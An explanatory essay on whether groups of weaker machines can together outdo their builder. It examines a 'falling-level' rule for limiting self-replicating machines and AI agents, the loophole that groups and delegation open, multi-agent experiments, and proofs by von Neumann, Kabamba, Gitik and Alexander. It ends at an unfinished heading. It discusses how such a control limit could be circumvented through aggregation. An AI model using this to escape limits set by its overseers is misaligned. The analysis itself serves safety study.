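# Can a group of weaker machines exceed the machine that built them?

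## What does the rule say, and where is the gap?

A self-replicating machine can build a working copy of itself from the materials around it. The mathematician John von Neumann introduced the idea in the late 1940s, and engineers have since proposed such machines for building industry on the Moon and for exploring other star systems. They are both attractive and dangerous because their population grows exponentially if every copy makes further copies. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) name the physicist Freeman Dyson as perhaps one of the earliest scientists to voice the worry, in a 1972 lecture. In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler called the worst case "grey goo", in which tiny replicators escape from a laboratory and multiply until they have ruined the living world.

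Drexler thought this unlikely and later regretted the phrase. Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University who works on replicating machines for the Moon, is also doubtful. He told Universe Today, in *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, that he was "not convinced of how realistic it is", but that people ask him most about uncontrolled replication. Designers therefore need an answer, and one simple candidate is a rule that a machine may build only machines weaker than itself.

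The rule compares a machine (the builder) with each machine it makes (its offspring), one at a time. It places no condition on what the offspring can do together.

### Two versions of the rule

Morosoph states the rule most plainly in *An Implication of the Zeroth Law of Robotics*, a journal entry on the technology site Slashdot. The law in the title comes from Isaac Asimov's fiction. His stories gave robots three laws, which Singer (2009) sets out in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*: a robot must not harm humans, must obey them, and must protect itself, with the earlier laws taking priority. Asimov later placed a "Zeroth Law" above these, which forbids a robot to harm humanity or to let humanity come to harm by doing nothing.

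Morosoph expects people to build war robots despite Asimov's laws, and proposes that robots that do not follow them should not reproduce. If such a robot has to build others, "they must have a lower complexity than itself, and carry the same condition." Any robot that can build robots and does not carry the rule should face destruction. The proposal is narrower than a general ban on building one's equal, because robots that follow Asimov's laws may reproduce as they like.

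Morosoph's reason is based on evolution. Copying introduces mutations, and a mutation that helps a robot and its offspring survive will spread at the expense of robots without it. Over many generations the robots would come to favour themselves and their relatives over people, and their built-in laws could also mutate. A robot that cannot reproduce cannot evolve in this way. Morosoph does not define "complexity", which could mean the number of parts, the length of the program or the range of things the robot can do.

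This reverses von Neumann's aim, which was to learn how machines could produce machines more complicated than themselves, as living things have over geological time. Freitas and Merkle argue that a replicator meant never to evolve should have a simpler and less capable design than the ones von Neumann had in mind. But their advice is about the design as a whole, and they do not ask that each generation be simpler than the last.

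*Keeping self-replicating nanobots in check*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies a similar idea to microscopic robots. An ordinary nanobot downloads its building instructions from a "master" nanobot and never copies them itself. The master holds a master copy in a different format, for instance a program that prints ordinary copies. It gets this master copy from a larger, second-order master, and so on upwards. No copy of the instructions can produce another copy at its own level, so a mutated copy can pass its fault to the levels below but cannot keep replicating indefinitely.

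"Level" here ranks copies of instructions. A nanobot at the lowest level could be as good as its master at every ordinary task, and the only thing it certainly lacks is a way to issue instructions at its own level. Of the two proposals, only Morosoph's requires the offspring to be a lesser machine in some general sense.

One commenter on the nanobot proposal objected that the hierarchy moves the problem up a level, since people would now have to worry about mutated masters. The post's author granted that a fault near the top would be serious, but replied that the top machines would be few and large, and so perhaps easier to control or destroy. Thomas Kwa raised a more damaging objection, which was that error-correcting computer memory already has an error rate nine orders of magnitude lower than that of human DNA, and that designers could push it low enough to expect less than one error among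 all the nanobots that will ever exist. The author then added a note at the top of the post conceding that checksums are probably enough when combined with error correction. A checksum is a short number computed from a piece of data, which no longer matches if the data changes.

That concession seems right about mutation, but mutation is only half of the problem. A machine that copies its design perfectly can still multiply without end, and a checksum can't catch a machine that designs something new and stronger, because it has made no copying error. A rule about levels can help with both.

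One of the two texts is a journal entry, and the other is a forum post whose author describes the idea as unimportant. Neither is a law, a technical standard or a regulator's proposal, so the rule deserves attention for its logic rather than for any official standing. It is not a standard item in informal discussions of the problem either. *Approaches to limiting self-replication* (Sitaker, 2016) lists four methods (large machines, instructions broadcast from a central transmitter, steps that need a human hand, and pairs of machine types that can build each other but not themselves), and falling levels are not one of them. Binding rules on advanced AI of any sort were still scarce in February 2026, when *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described most risk-management initiatives as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn some practices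 into legal requirements.

### Why every line of descent ends

Neither proposer writes out the argument that makes the rule attractive, though the nanobot post comes close. If every machine has a level, a whole number no lower than zero that represents its strength, then a builder at level L may make offspring only at level L − 1 or below. The same rule applies to the offspring, so their own offspring are at L − 2 or below, and machines in generation k are at L − k or below. Since levels cannot drop below zero, k cannot exceed L. A builder at level 3 can have at most three generations of descendants, because a machine at level 0 has nothing weaker to build.

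This is true because any strictly decreasing sequence of whole numbers must end. It holds however clever the machines are and whatever they are made of, as long as they obey the rule.

The argument needs the clause about carrying the same condition. Without it, a level-3 machine could build a level-2 machine that was free to build a level-5 one. The levels must also be whole numbers. Otherwise a family could run 3, 2.5, 2.25, 2.125 and so on for ever, with each machine weaker than its builder and none reaching 2. Morosoph's "complexity" would meet this requirement if it meant a count of parts, but the limit might then be too loose to matter. A machine with 10,000 parts could build one with 9,999, and the line could run for thousands of generations before it had to stop.

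The falling order also rules out loops. Sitaker's paired machines, where type A builds type B and type B builds type A, cannot satisfy the rule, because A would have to be both stronger and weaker than B.

### Depth and width

The rule applies to one line of descent at a time and does not address how many machines each generation contains.

Suppose a builder at level 3 makes ten machines at level 2, each of those makes ten at level 1, and each of those makes ten at level 0. The family then has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 machines, and all 1,110 offspring obey the rule. With b offspring per machine and a builder at level L, the total is 1 + b + b² + … + b^L. The builder's level limits how many terms the sum can have, but the rule does not fix b, which determines how large the terms get.

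Freitas and Merkle do the same calculation for a smaller family. If a replicator makes two daughters and then stops, and each daughter does the same, there are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 machines after two cycles. If the original makes another two in the second cycle, there are 9. This small difference compounds over further cycles.

The figure of ten offspring was an assumption, not part of the rule. With no limit on offspring, the total has no upper bound, even for a level-1 builder, which can keep making level-0 machines as long as its materials last. The offspring don't have to be weak, either. A level-3 builder can make a million machines, all at level 2.

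The closest peer-reviewed proposal to the rule, *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022), limits width, the number of offspring each machine can make. It borrows from telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten each time a cell divides. Each machine would have a tail of blank memory cells. Before every replication, the machine would lose one cell from its tail, and the offspring would inherit the shortened tail. Each replication would therefore reduce the parent's own capacity to build. The falling-level rule has no such effect on the parent, so a level-3 machine that has made a thousand offspring is still at level 3 and may make a thousand more.

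Even with that extra restraint, Ellery calculates that two offspring per generation for 13 generations give about 1.5 million machines. Parents keep building alongside their children, so the population triples each generation (3 to the power of 13 is 1,594,323). If every machine had stopped after its first two offspring, the total would have been 16,383. The design needs a second counter to hold the number at two per generation, and Ellery acknowledges that this adds another thing that can fail. If it does, replication can run out of control, much as a cancer does.

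A stricter scheme than either has the same gap. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* describes "limited assemblers", manufacturing machines that cannot copy themselves and whose products cannot copy themselves either. This limits the assembler to one generation of products, but it can make as many of them as its time and material allow. The chapter reports Ralph Merkle's view that self-replication is the ability to watch, which is reasonable for grey goo. But preventing the products from reproducing would not resolve a worry about what a large number of them could do together.

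Width also makes the rule harder to enforce. Suppose each new machine independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of lacking the condition it should carry. The chance of at least one failure is then about 0.3 per cent in a single line of three offspring, and about 67 per cent among the 1,110 offspring of the level-3 builder. Sitaker makes a related point in favour of large machines, noting that an animal's body consists of trillions of nearly autonomous cells, most of which could separately start runaway growth.

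### The aggregation loophole

A per-machine rule compares each new machine with its builder, one at a time. Machines that each satisfy such a rule can still exceed the builder together, and this gap is called the aggregation loophole.

Whether a group of weaker machines can exceed its builder depends on how their abilities combine, not just on how many there are. A thousand weak machines can carry more bricks than one strong machine, provided that each can lift a brick. It is much less obvious that a thousand weak chess players could agree on better moves than one strong player. That would depend on how they reached agreement and on what counts as exceeding. Counting a machine's descendants shows only that the rule allows a large group.

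The loophole also leaves Morosoph's original purpose mostly intact. Lines of descent still end, so selection has only a few generations in which to favour selfish robots, however many robots each generation contains. But the rule does much less than its wording suggests for someone who wants to prevent machines from making anything that can outdo them.

### The same question for AI systems

Software already offers plenty of cases for studying whether weaker machines can together outdo a stronger one, so there is no need to wait for self-replicating robots. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and chat assistants run on such models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can make plans, carry out multi-step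 tasks and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. An agent might write a file, place an order on a website or delegate part of the job to another agent.

Delegation is the closest such software ordinarily comes to building offspring. An agent that hands parts of its work to weaker agents obeys the per-machine rule, and it can easily add more of them because each new one takes computing time, whereas a robot would need metal and a factory. Researchers can also make the comparison without building anything, by giving the same problems to one strong model and several weaker ones that already exist.

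The usual stand-in for a machine's level is a benchmark score, the result a system gets on a standardised test, such as the share of a fixed set of programming problems it solves. Unlike "complexity", this gives a number, but only for one test, and two models can rank in the opposite order on another. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues also report consistent gaps between agents' apparent abilities on benchmarks and the real tasks they perform reliably.

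Separate models need an organiser to combine their work. The organiser, which engineers often call a "scaffold" or "orchestrator", is a program or model that splits a task, assigns the parts and joins the results. It may be a few lines of code that count votes, or it may be a capable model. If the builder itself acts as the organiser, the group includes a member that is not weaker than the builder, and the group's success would be little evidence of what the weaker machines can do by themselves.

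## What would it mean for a group to exceed its builder?

The per-machine rule uses a level for each machine but none for a group, so anyone who says that a group exceeds its builder has to define the group's level. It could be the level of the best member, the sum of the members' resources, or the group's joint performance on a set of tasks. The same machines can fall short of the builder on one of these measures and far exceed it on another.

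### The best member

If we measure a group's strength by its strongest member, no group can exceed its builder, because every offspring is weaker than the builder. This holds however many offspring the group has and whatever they achieve together, so this measure can never detect the aggregation loophole.

The measure suits some tasks, such as jumping, since a thousand people who can each jump one metre cannot jump two metres together. But it assumes that the members add nothing to one another, which is the point in dispute.

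### The sum of resources

Adding up resources has the opposite problem, because it lets a group exceed its builder almost too easily. If the builder has R units of some resource and each of its offspring has r, the group exceeds the builder once it has more than R/r members, and a builder with enough materials can always make that many.

Computer hardware gives a real example of the arithmetic. The American company NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 system links 72 of its Blackwell chips. Huawei lacks access to the most advanced chip-making, partly because of export controls, so it uses more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) estimate that each Huawei chip has about one-third of the performance of NVIDIA's, but that the whole system has almost double the performance of NVIDIA's system. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's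 new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* lists the figures behind that estimate in petaflops, each a thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second.

| | NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 |
| Computation per chip | 2.5 petaflops | 0.78 petaflops |
| Total computation | 180 petaflops | 300 petaflops |
| Power | 145 kW | 559 kW |
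| Computation per kilowatt | 1.24 petaflops | 0.54 petaflops |

Huawei would have needed only 231 of its chips to pass NVIDIA's total of 180 petaflops. Huawei's system has the higher total, but it draws 3.9 times as much power on these figures (Patel and colleagues put it at 4.1). At equal power, NVIDIA's system would be ahead, because its 145 kilowatts would run only about 100 of Huawei's chips, which would supply about 78 petaflops.

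Even the total depends on what one counts. NVIDIA's *GB200 NVL72* lists 360 petaflops for the same 16-bit number format, which is more than Huawei's 300. The NVIDIA figure probably assumes "sparsity", which lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero and can double its peak speed on suitable data. According to a footnote in *GB300 NVL72*, NVIDIA's page for a sister product, such figures assume sparsity unless otherwise noted. The figures of 300 and 180 both exclude it, so comparing them is fairer.

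A sum also doesn't show that the members can work together on one problem. To make that possible, Huawei used four of the system's 16 racks only for the switches that connect the rest. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that bandwidth between groups of eight chips is less than 3 per cent lower than bandwidth within a group. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech for Huawei, Xu (2025) described the result as working "like a single computer". NVIDIA similarly describes its 72 chips as acting "as a single, massive GPU", so the stronger chips in this comparison were also a group.

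Huawei plans to take the approach much further. Xu announced a system of 8,192 newer chips for the end of 2026 and projected that it would have 56.8 times as many chips as a coming NVIDIA system and 6.7 times the computing power. By those figures, each Huawei chip would have about an eighth of the power of its NVIDIA counterpart. These are Huawei's forecasts about its own product and a competitor's. None of this is a case of machines exceeding their builder, since NVIDIA's system did not make Huawei's chips.

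### Joint performance

The worry behind the loophole is about what a group can do, and only joint performance measures that directly. Someone has to give the whole group a task and score the result, because joint performance can't be inferred from the members' individual levels.

*Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* summarises work by Woolley and colleagues, who gave groups of people a range of tasks and scored each group as they would score a person. A single statistical factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in the results, which is within the usual range for tests of individuals, so a group may have something like a general level of ability. But *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) pooled results from 857 groups and found only a moderate correlation, 0.26, between this factor and performance on other group tasks. A group's score on one set of tasks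 therefore seems a rather weak guide to its score on another. Only four of the pooled studies had controlled for how intelligent the individual members were.

*Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines collective intelligence in AI agents as a group output better than the best that any member produces alone. This is a lower bar than exceeding the builder, because the builder is stronger than every member. If the builder scores 80, the best member 60 and the group 70, the group meets this definition but still scores below its builder.

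Li and colleagues applied the definition to MoltBook, a social network with over two million AI agents. They posed as ordinary members and posted tasks ranging from simple counting games to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. The network did far worse than individual frontier models, the most capable of the time. Most posts received no reply, and threads rarely went beyond one reply.

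The MoltBook result is a good reason not to infer joint performance from a large sum. It is much weaker evidence about a group built for a purpose, because nobody had organised the MoltBook agents or given them any reason to cooperate. The agents that did engage with a post often combined the scattered information correctly.

The result of a test can also depend on what the group is compared with. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, formed teams of four different models, let them discuss each problem for four rounds, and took a majority vote. On 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the team got 28 per cent right and its best single model got 29 per cent. At least one of the four models was right on 47.5 per cent of the questions. The team's score was therefore about 3 per cent lower than its best member's, and 41 per cent lower than that of a perfect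 selector, which would choose a right answer whenever any member had one. Pappu and colleagues report the larger gap as their main result.

The loophole requires a comparison with a builder outside the team, which neither of these comparisons quite provides. But a team that cannot match its own best member cannot match a stronger builder either. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the team scored 63 per cent and its best member scored 73.5 per cent, so discussion and voting can make a group do much worse than its best member would alone.

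### Weaker at what?

The rule also assumes that one can always rank two machines. Suppose machine A takes an hour over each problem and gets 90 per cent right, while machine B takes a minute and gets 70 per cent right. A is more accurate, but B solves an average of 42 problems an hour, compared with 0.9 for A. If A builds a thousand machines like B, it breaks the rule only if "level" means output rather than accuracy.

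The same hardware can produce output at very different rates under different time limits. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* reports tests in which each of the system's chips produced 1,943 tokens (short pieces of text) per second when the wait for each new token could be up to 50 milliseconds, but only 538 when the wait had to be under 15 milliseconds. A chip that steadily produced 1,000 tokens per second would be weaker than one of these chips under the 50-millisecond limit but stronger under the 15-millisecond limit.

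Specialised machines are even harder to rank. On a test with ten questions in each of ten subjects, a builder that gets eight right in every subject scores 80. Suppose it builds ten machines that each answer every question correctly in one subject and none in the others. Each scores 10, making it much weaker overall than the builder, but together they can score 100, provided that each question reaches the right specialist.

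One could object that these offspring aren't really weaker, since each beats the builder in its own subject. A stricter rule could require offspring to be weaker in every subject, which would exclude these ten. Even under that rule, a group of weaker machines could still outdo the builder at work like carrying bricks, where their efforts add up. The stricter rule would also be harder to apply, because somebody would have to decide how finely to divide the subjects. If each problem counted as its own subject, the rule would forbid the builder from making any machine that could solve even one problem the builder could not.

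Real machines often can't be ranked in a single order from weaker to stronger. Xu described two planned chips, the Ascend 950PR and 950DT, that share the same processor design. The PR has cheaper memory and suits a language model's prompt-reading stage, while the DT has faster memory and suits the stage when the model writes its answer. The DT would rank higher on memory speed, but the PR might well rank higher on prompts read per dollar. Similarly, Pappu and colleagues found that weaker language models sometimes solved problems that stronger ones got wrong.

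### Five conditions for a decisive test

An experiment that settled whether weaker machines can exceed their builder would have to meet five conditions:

1. Every member scores below the builder on the chosen measure.
2. The builder made the members.
3. Neither the builder nor any stronger machine helps the group.
4. The experimenters state the resources of both sides.
5. The group and the builder face the same tasks.

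Researchers who compare several weaker models with a stronger one usually get the scores and tasks right by choosing models with known results and giving both sides the same benchmark. But in most of these experiments, people at AI companies built the weaker models, and the strong model only stands in for a builder.

This could bias the results in either direction. A builder could design machines that make up for one another's weaknesses, and together they might do better than models that happened to be available. But a builder might be unable to make anything as good as a model that a company spent large sums to train. Experiments with a stand-in builder can show that a group of weaker machines can outdo a stronger one, but not that the stronger one could create such a group.

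Much of the existing work also fails to meet even the condition about scores. Pappu and colleagues note that most research on groups of language models uses copies of the same model. If the group's opponent is another copy, the members are its equals, so the rule would have prevented it from building them.

Help that a group gets from outside is easy to overlook. In one version of their experiment, Pappu and colleagues told the team which member had the most expertise on each problem. The team's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 28 to 36 per cent, and it beat its best single model on four of the five benchmarks. But the team had not identified the experts itself. The researchers had done so by marking the members' separate answers beforehand.

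A builder could also help the group in advance by spending a year solving problems and storing the solutions in a thousand very simple machines. The machines would then beat the builder in a one-hour exam on those problems. A sensible test would use problems new to both sides and count the time and computation the builder spent on the machines among the group's resources.

Requiring a comparison to state the resources each side used is weaker than requiring those resources to be equal. Even when the resources are stated, a group can win by using a hundred times as much computation as its builder. Comparing the two on equal budgets addresses a separate question, which is whether the group has any advantage apart from its size.

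### Copying and retrying

The rule forbids a builder from copying itself, because a copy is not weaker, but allows it to retry a failed task any number of times. Copying and retrying are quite similar, since ten attempts in a row by one machine take roughly the same computation as one attempt each by ten copies. The main difference is that the copies finish in a tenth of the time.

The result of comparing a group with its builder depends on whether time matters. Suppose the builder solves a problem on 50 per cent of its attempts and each offspring on 30 per cent. Each attempt takes an hour and is independent of the others, and a correct answer is easy to recognise. After one hour, ten offspring have a 97.2 per cent chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of at least one success, while the builder has a 50 per cent chance. If the builder keeps trying, its chance rises to 96.9 per cent after five hours and 98.4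 per cent after six.

If somebody needs the answer within the hour, the proper comparison is with a single attempt by the builder, and the group is far ahead. If they can wait, the builder should get retries. The group can retry too, but with no deadline both approach certainty of solving any problem they can sometimes solve, and the difference between them disappears. The group then exceeds its builder only if it can solve problems that the builder would never solve, however often it tried.

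He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, use a test close to this for groups of copies of one model. They calculate how many independent attempts would generate the same amount of text as the group. To pass the test's three levels, the group must beat one attempt, then a majority vote among the independent attempts, and finally the chance that at least one of those attempts is right. No method of choosing among the separate answers can do better than that last level, so a group that beats it must have reached some correct answers that the independent attempts did not contain.

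The top level is generous to a builder that retries, because a real builder may not be able to tell which of its answers is right. It would still be the right standard for a claim that a group can do things its builder cannot do at all, but it would be too strict for a claim that the group can do things sooner than its builder.

On some tasks, retrying cannot replace copying. A machine that guards one gate cannot guard another at the same time, and a spacecraft usually gets only one attempt at a landing. A builder that needs to be in a hundred places at once can only send weaker machines. Other tasks have to be done in order because each step depends on the one before. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) notes that groups of models tend to do better on tasks that can be split into parallel parts but can do worse on sequential ones, where messages take time and members make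 coordination mistakes. On sequential tasks, the ban on copying makes little difference to the builder, since its copies would have spent most of their time waiting for one another.

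## Do proofs that offspring must be weaker also cover groups?

The falling-level rule would be unnecessary if machines could only build weaker machines. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann (1948) gave a plausible argument for this limit, but pointed out that living things contradict it. He argued that if machine A can build machine B, A must in some way contain a complete description of B, along with the equipment to read and act on it, so A should be more complicated than B. He called this loss of complexity a "degenerating tendency". Organisms, however, produce offspring as complex as themselves, and evolution has even increased their complexity over long periods.

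Later authors have proved versions of the claim under stated conditions. Like the rule, their theorems compare one parent with one child, so they don't settle whether the result holds when the child is a group.

### Von Neumann's threshold

Von Neumann resolved the conflict with a complexity threshold. Machines below it can build only simpler machines, while those above it can copy themselves or build something more complex.

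He supported this with a design for a machine that copies itself. It has a constructor, which builds whatever a description specifies, a copier, which duplicates descriptions, and a controller, which runs the other two. When the machine receives a description of these three parts, the controller has the constructor build a new set, has the copier duplicate the description, and then inserts the duplicate into the new machine. The result is a full replica that can also copy itself. The machine uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as text to copy, so the description never has to contain a description of itself.

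The same design can also build another machine, F, if the description covers it along with the three parts. Each copy then includes an F. A change to F's part of the description passes to all later generations without stopping them from reproducing. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on self-reproducing machines, von Neumann showed that offspring could perform more complex tasks than their parents this way. The extra complexity must have a source, and in his scheme a larger product needs a longer description.

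According to Freitas and Merkle, von Neumann found that a machine can copy itself without loss if it is a general-purpose computer, can handle the materials it is made of, and can build any machine that a given stock of parts allows. They also cite McMullin, who considers the last condition absurdly stronger than self-replication needs, so the true complexity threshold may be much lower. Von Neumann guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, but he never defined complexity or calculated the threshold, as Menezes and Kabamba (2008) note in *On the Seeding of Self-Reproducing Systems*.

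If von Neumann was right, a sufficiently complex machine can build its equal or better, so anyone who wants its offspring to be weaker must impose that as a rule. Simpler machines would have weaker offspring without such a rule, but his argument for this doesn't extend to groups. A builder needs only one description of a machine to make a thousand copies of it. The builder may well be more complicated than each copy, but that doesn't establish how it compares with all thousand working together.

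### Generation rank

Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011), in *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems*, turned the threshold into a theorem by replacing "complexity" with a defined quantity, the generation rank. Menezes and Kabamba define a generation system as a set of machines, a set of resources, and a function that takes one machine and one resource and returns a product, which may or may not be another machine. A machine here can be a robot, a bacterium or a piece of software.

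A machine's rank is the number of the last set it belongs to in the sequence M₀, M₁, M₂, and so on. M₀ contains all machines, and each later set contains the machines that can make some machine in the set before it. In a system with finitely many machines, the sets eventually stop shrinking, and the machines that remain have "full" rank.

Suppose A can make B, B can make C, and C can make no machines. A fourth machine, D, can make only copies of itself. M₀ contains all four, M₁ contains A, B and D, M₂ contains A and D, and every set from M₃ onwards contains only D. C therefore has rank 0, B has rank 1 and A has rank 2. D has full rank, which in this system is 3.

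The proof that rank falls is short. A has rank 2, so it is in M₂ but not in M₃. If A could make even one machine in M₂, it would by definition belong to M₃. Everything A makes must therefore have rank 1 or 0. The same reasoning works for every machine below full rank. Only a machine with full rank can have offspring of the same rank. Full rank is the von Neumann threshold in this theory, and all descendants of a machine below it stay below it.

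Kabamba and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated robot arm that picks up the components of another arm and puts them in place. Small placement errors grew from one generation to the next until reproduction failed. When the arm could sense and correct its errors, it kept reproducing. The calculated thresholds matched the simulation in both cases.

For a machine below the threshold, rank is the length of the longest line of descendants it can have. A builder at level L that obeys the falling-level rule can have at most L generations of descendants, so its rank is at most L. The theorem therefore strengthens the argument about depth, but rank measures only the ability to keep a line of descendants going. A pocket calculator and a machine that plays perfect chess but builds nothing both have rank 0.

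The theory also doesn't rank groups, because its function takes one machine at a time. Helpers can be included only as resources, which Menezes and Kabamba allow to contain machines. They note that some systems need this because a parent can't be copied without help from its own offspring. Their examples include the nitrogen cycle in a new aquarium and the Krebs cycle, a loop of chemical reactions in living cells.

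### When several machines build together

The mathematician Rita Gitik removed this restriction. Her 2018 paper, *Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View*, defines generation as a function from a set of machines and a set of resources to a set of machines. This is written G: 2^M × 2^R → 2^M, where 2^M and 2^R are the collections of all subsets of the machines M and the resources R. She gives two practical reasons for using sets. Several robots may have to work at the same time to make a new one, and a family of robots working together may make more than one.

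A set of machines is self-replicating if, given suitable resources, it produces exactly itself. Mathematicians call such a set a fixed point. One of Gitik's examples closely resembles the falling-level rule. In it, the "machines" are polynomials, and each one "builds" its derivative. So t³ builds 3t², which builds 6t, which builds 6, which builds 0. The highest power drops by one each time, and the only polynomial that reproduces itself is zero. If the machines also include other functions, successive generations need not decline, because the exponential function eᵗ is its own derivative and so copies itself forever.

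If sets of machines can be builders, a group can build things that none of its members can build alone. Suppose that P and Q can each build nothing alone, but together can build another P and another Q. Each has rank 0. In the older theory, a builder X that makes one of each would have rank 1 and should have no descendants beyond its children. In Gitik's version, the pair can go on reproducing indefinitely. Checking P and Q one at a time would not reveal this, although whether the falling-level rule forbids it depends on how the rule treats joint parents.

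Gitik wanted the definition for a different purpose, to make it cheaper to send a robot colony into space. Menezes and Kabamba estimate that each unit of payload requires eighty extra units of mass at launch, so it would help to send only a "seed", a part of the colony that can build the rest. In *A New Solution to the Optimal Seeding Problem*, Gitik (2018) finds the cheapest seed by drawing a graph with one point for every subset of the machines and searching the paths that lead to the whole colony. The graph grows very quickly with the number of machines, since twenty machines have 1,048,576 subsets. These engineers are trying to produce a colony that outdoes the machines that founded it.

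Gitik does not rank her sets, but the method of Kabamba and colleagues applies to them if each set counts as a single machine. If a builder can make a group in one step, the builder's line of descendants is at least one generation longer than the group's, or both lines can go on for ever. So the group can tie with its builder on rank, as the pair P and Q does with X, but can never exceed it. This is only because everything the group goes on to build also counts as a descendant of the builder.

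### Alexander's theorem

The most ambitious proof, in Alexander's *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020), concerns idealised machines with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that they can attempt any reasonable well-defined task. It shows that if one such machine builds another without help, the parent must score higher than the child on one measure of mathematical knowledge.

The measure uses ordinals, which extend the whole numbers. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the whole numbers and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Alexander assigns ordinals to computer programs that print other programs. A program is a "notation" if everything it prints is also a notation. Its ordinal is the smallest one greater than the ordinals of everything it prints. He uses the smallest collection of programs that fits this definition, built up from a program that prints nothing.

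| Program | What it prints | Its ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| End | Nothing | 0 |
| Print "End" | The program with ordinal 0 | 1 |
| Print "Print 'End'" | The program with ordinal 1 | 2 |
| A loop that never stops | Programs with ordinals 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on | ω |
| A program that prints the loop | The program with ordinal ω | ω + 1 |

A program that prints itself does not qualify, because its ordinal would have to be greater than itself.

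A machine's score is the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals denoted by the programs it knows to be notations. A toy machine that recognised only the first three programs in the table as notations would score 3. The machines in the theorem would score far higher, because they know everything that follows logically from what they know.

Alexander makes three assumptions. Both machines are truthful, which means that everything they know is true. The parent knows the child's code, which he takes to follow from having written it unaided. The parent also knows that the child is truthful. The proof then runs as follows:

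1. Imagine that somebody orders the child to spend eternity listing the largest notations it can think of. The child is a computer program, so there is a program P that prints exactly this list.
2. The parent can write P. It writes a general program that works out what any given machine would list under that order, and pastes in the child's code.
3. The parent knows that the child is truthful, so it knows that everything on the list really is a notation. P prints nothing but notations, so P is a notation too, and the parent knows this.
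4. P's ordinal is the smallest one greater than everything on the child's list, which is also the child's score. The parent knows P, so its own score must be greater than P's ordinal, and therefore greater than the child's score.

If the child were the toy machine with a score of 3, P would print the first three programs in the table and have the ordinal 3. A parent that knew P would score at least 4.

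The parent only has to paste one piece of text into another and reason about the result, without running P, so the proof holds even if the child is far too large or fast for the parent to simulate. The proof also covers a parent that picks the child at random from a list of designs. If the parent knows that the child will be truthful whichever design is picked, it knows that every design on the list is truthful, so each must score lower than the parent.

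No sequence of ordinals can fall for ever, so a line of such machines, each built by the one before, must end. Alexander compares this with the Knight-Darwin Law in biology, the principle that no organism's descendants can fertilise themselves for ever without an occasional cross with another individual. The earlier argument about falling levels still holds with ordinals, except that the builder's level may not set a maximum number of generations. A builder at level ω can have a child at any finite level, so its line must end but has no maximum length.

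Any program can print a copy of itself, and a copy is surely not weaker. Alexander agrees that a program can do this, but says the parent can't know that the copy is truthful. If it did, it would know that it was truthful itself, and versions of Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that an idealised truthful machine cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness. The theorem therefore applies only to offspring that the parent knows to be truthful. A parent that builds machines without knowing this could build its equal or, with luck, its superior.

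Another objection is that knowing about large ordinals has little to do with intelligence. Alexander argues that naming ever larger ordinals takes creativity and the ability to generalise. But he accepts that a machine could be good at solving problems and poor at ordinals, and that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for his measure. This concession is important for the aggregation loophole. He also says that the child may run faster than its parent and do better in real-time environments, so descendants could look more practical with each generation while their scores fell. He likens this to a mathematical game in which a hydra seems to grow as the player cuts off its heads, but always dies in the end.

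### Two parents with secrets

Alexander's proof fails if two machines, X and X′, each write half of the child's code and keep their half secret from the other. If they trust each other, both can trust the child. But neither has the full code, so neither can carry out the second step of the proof, in which the parent pastes the child's code into its own program. The theorem therefore no longer requires the child to score below either parent.

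Alexander notes that if a machine X₀ single-handedly builds two machines, X and X′, and lets them collaborate in secret, the grandchild they build probably won't be more knowledgeable than X₀. X₀ knows the code of both parents. If it can infer from this what code the two will write, and that the result will be truthful, then reasoning similar to the original proof puts the grandchild below X₀, though it may still score higher than both of its parents.

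The builder is such an ancestor for every group that the falling-level rule allows. The proof also seems to extend to the group itself, although Alexander states it for a single child. If the builder knows the code of all its offspring, how they exchange messages, and that each of them is truthful, it can treat the whole group as one large program. Pooling what they know gives truthful machines more true facts, and whatever they deduce from those facts is also true. The builder can therefore write a program that prints everything the group would list, so its own score must again be higher than the group's, however many members the group has.

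On this measure, a group with no outside source of knowledge appears unable to exceed the machine that built it. If X and X′ took in outside information that X₀ lacked, X₀ could no longer work out what they would write.

Alexander speculates that people worried about losing control of AGI might limit its variety. At the extreme, they would build only one, and the theorem would then limit how far it could reproduce. I doubt this would protect them much, because the theorem limits a type of mathematical knowledge but not speed or practical skill. Today's AI systems also don't meet the theorem's assumptions. Language models regularly make false statements, so a model that built another could hardly know that its offspring was truthful.

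### Could the builder simulate the group?

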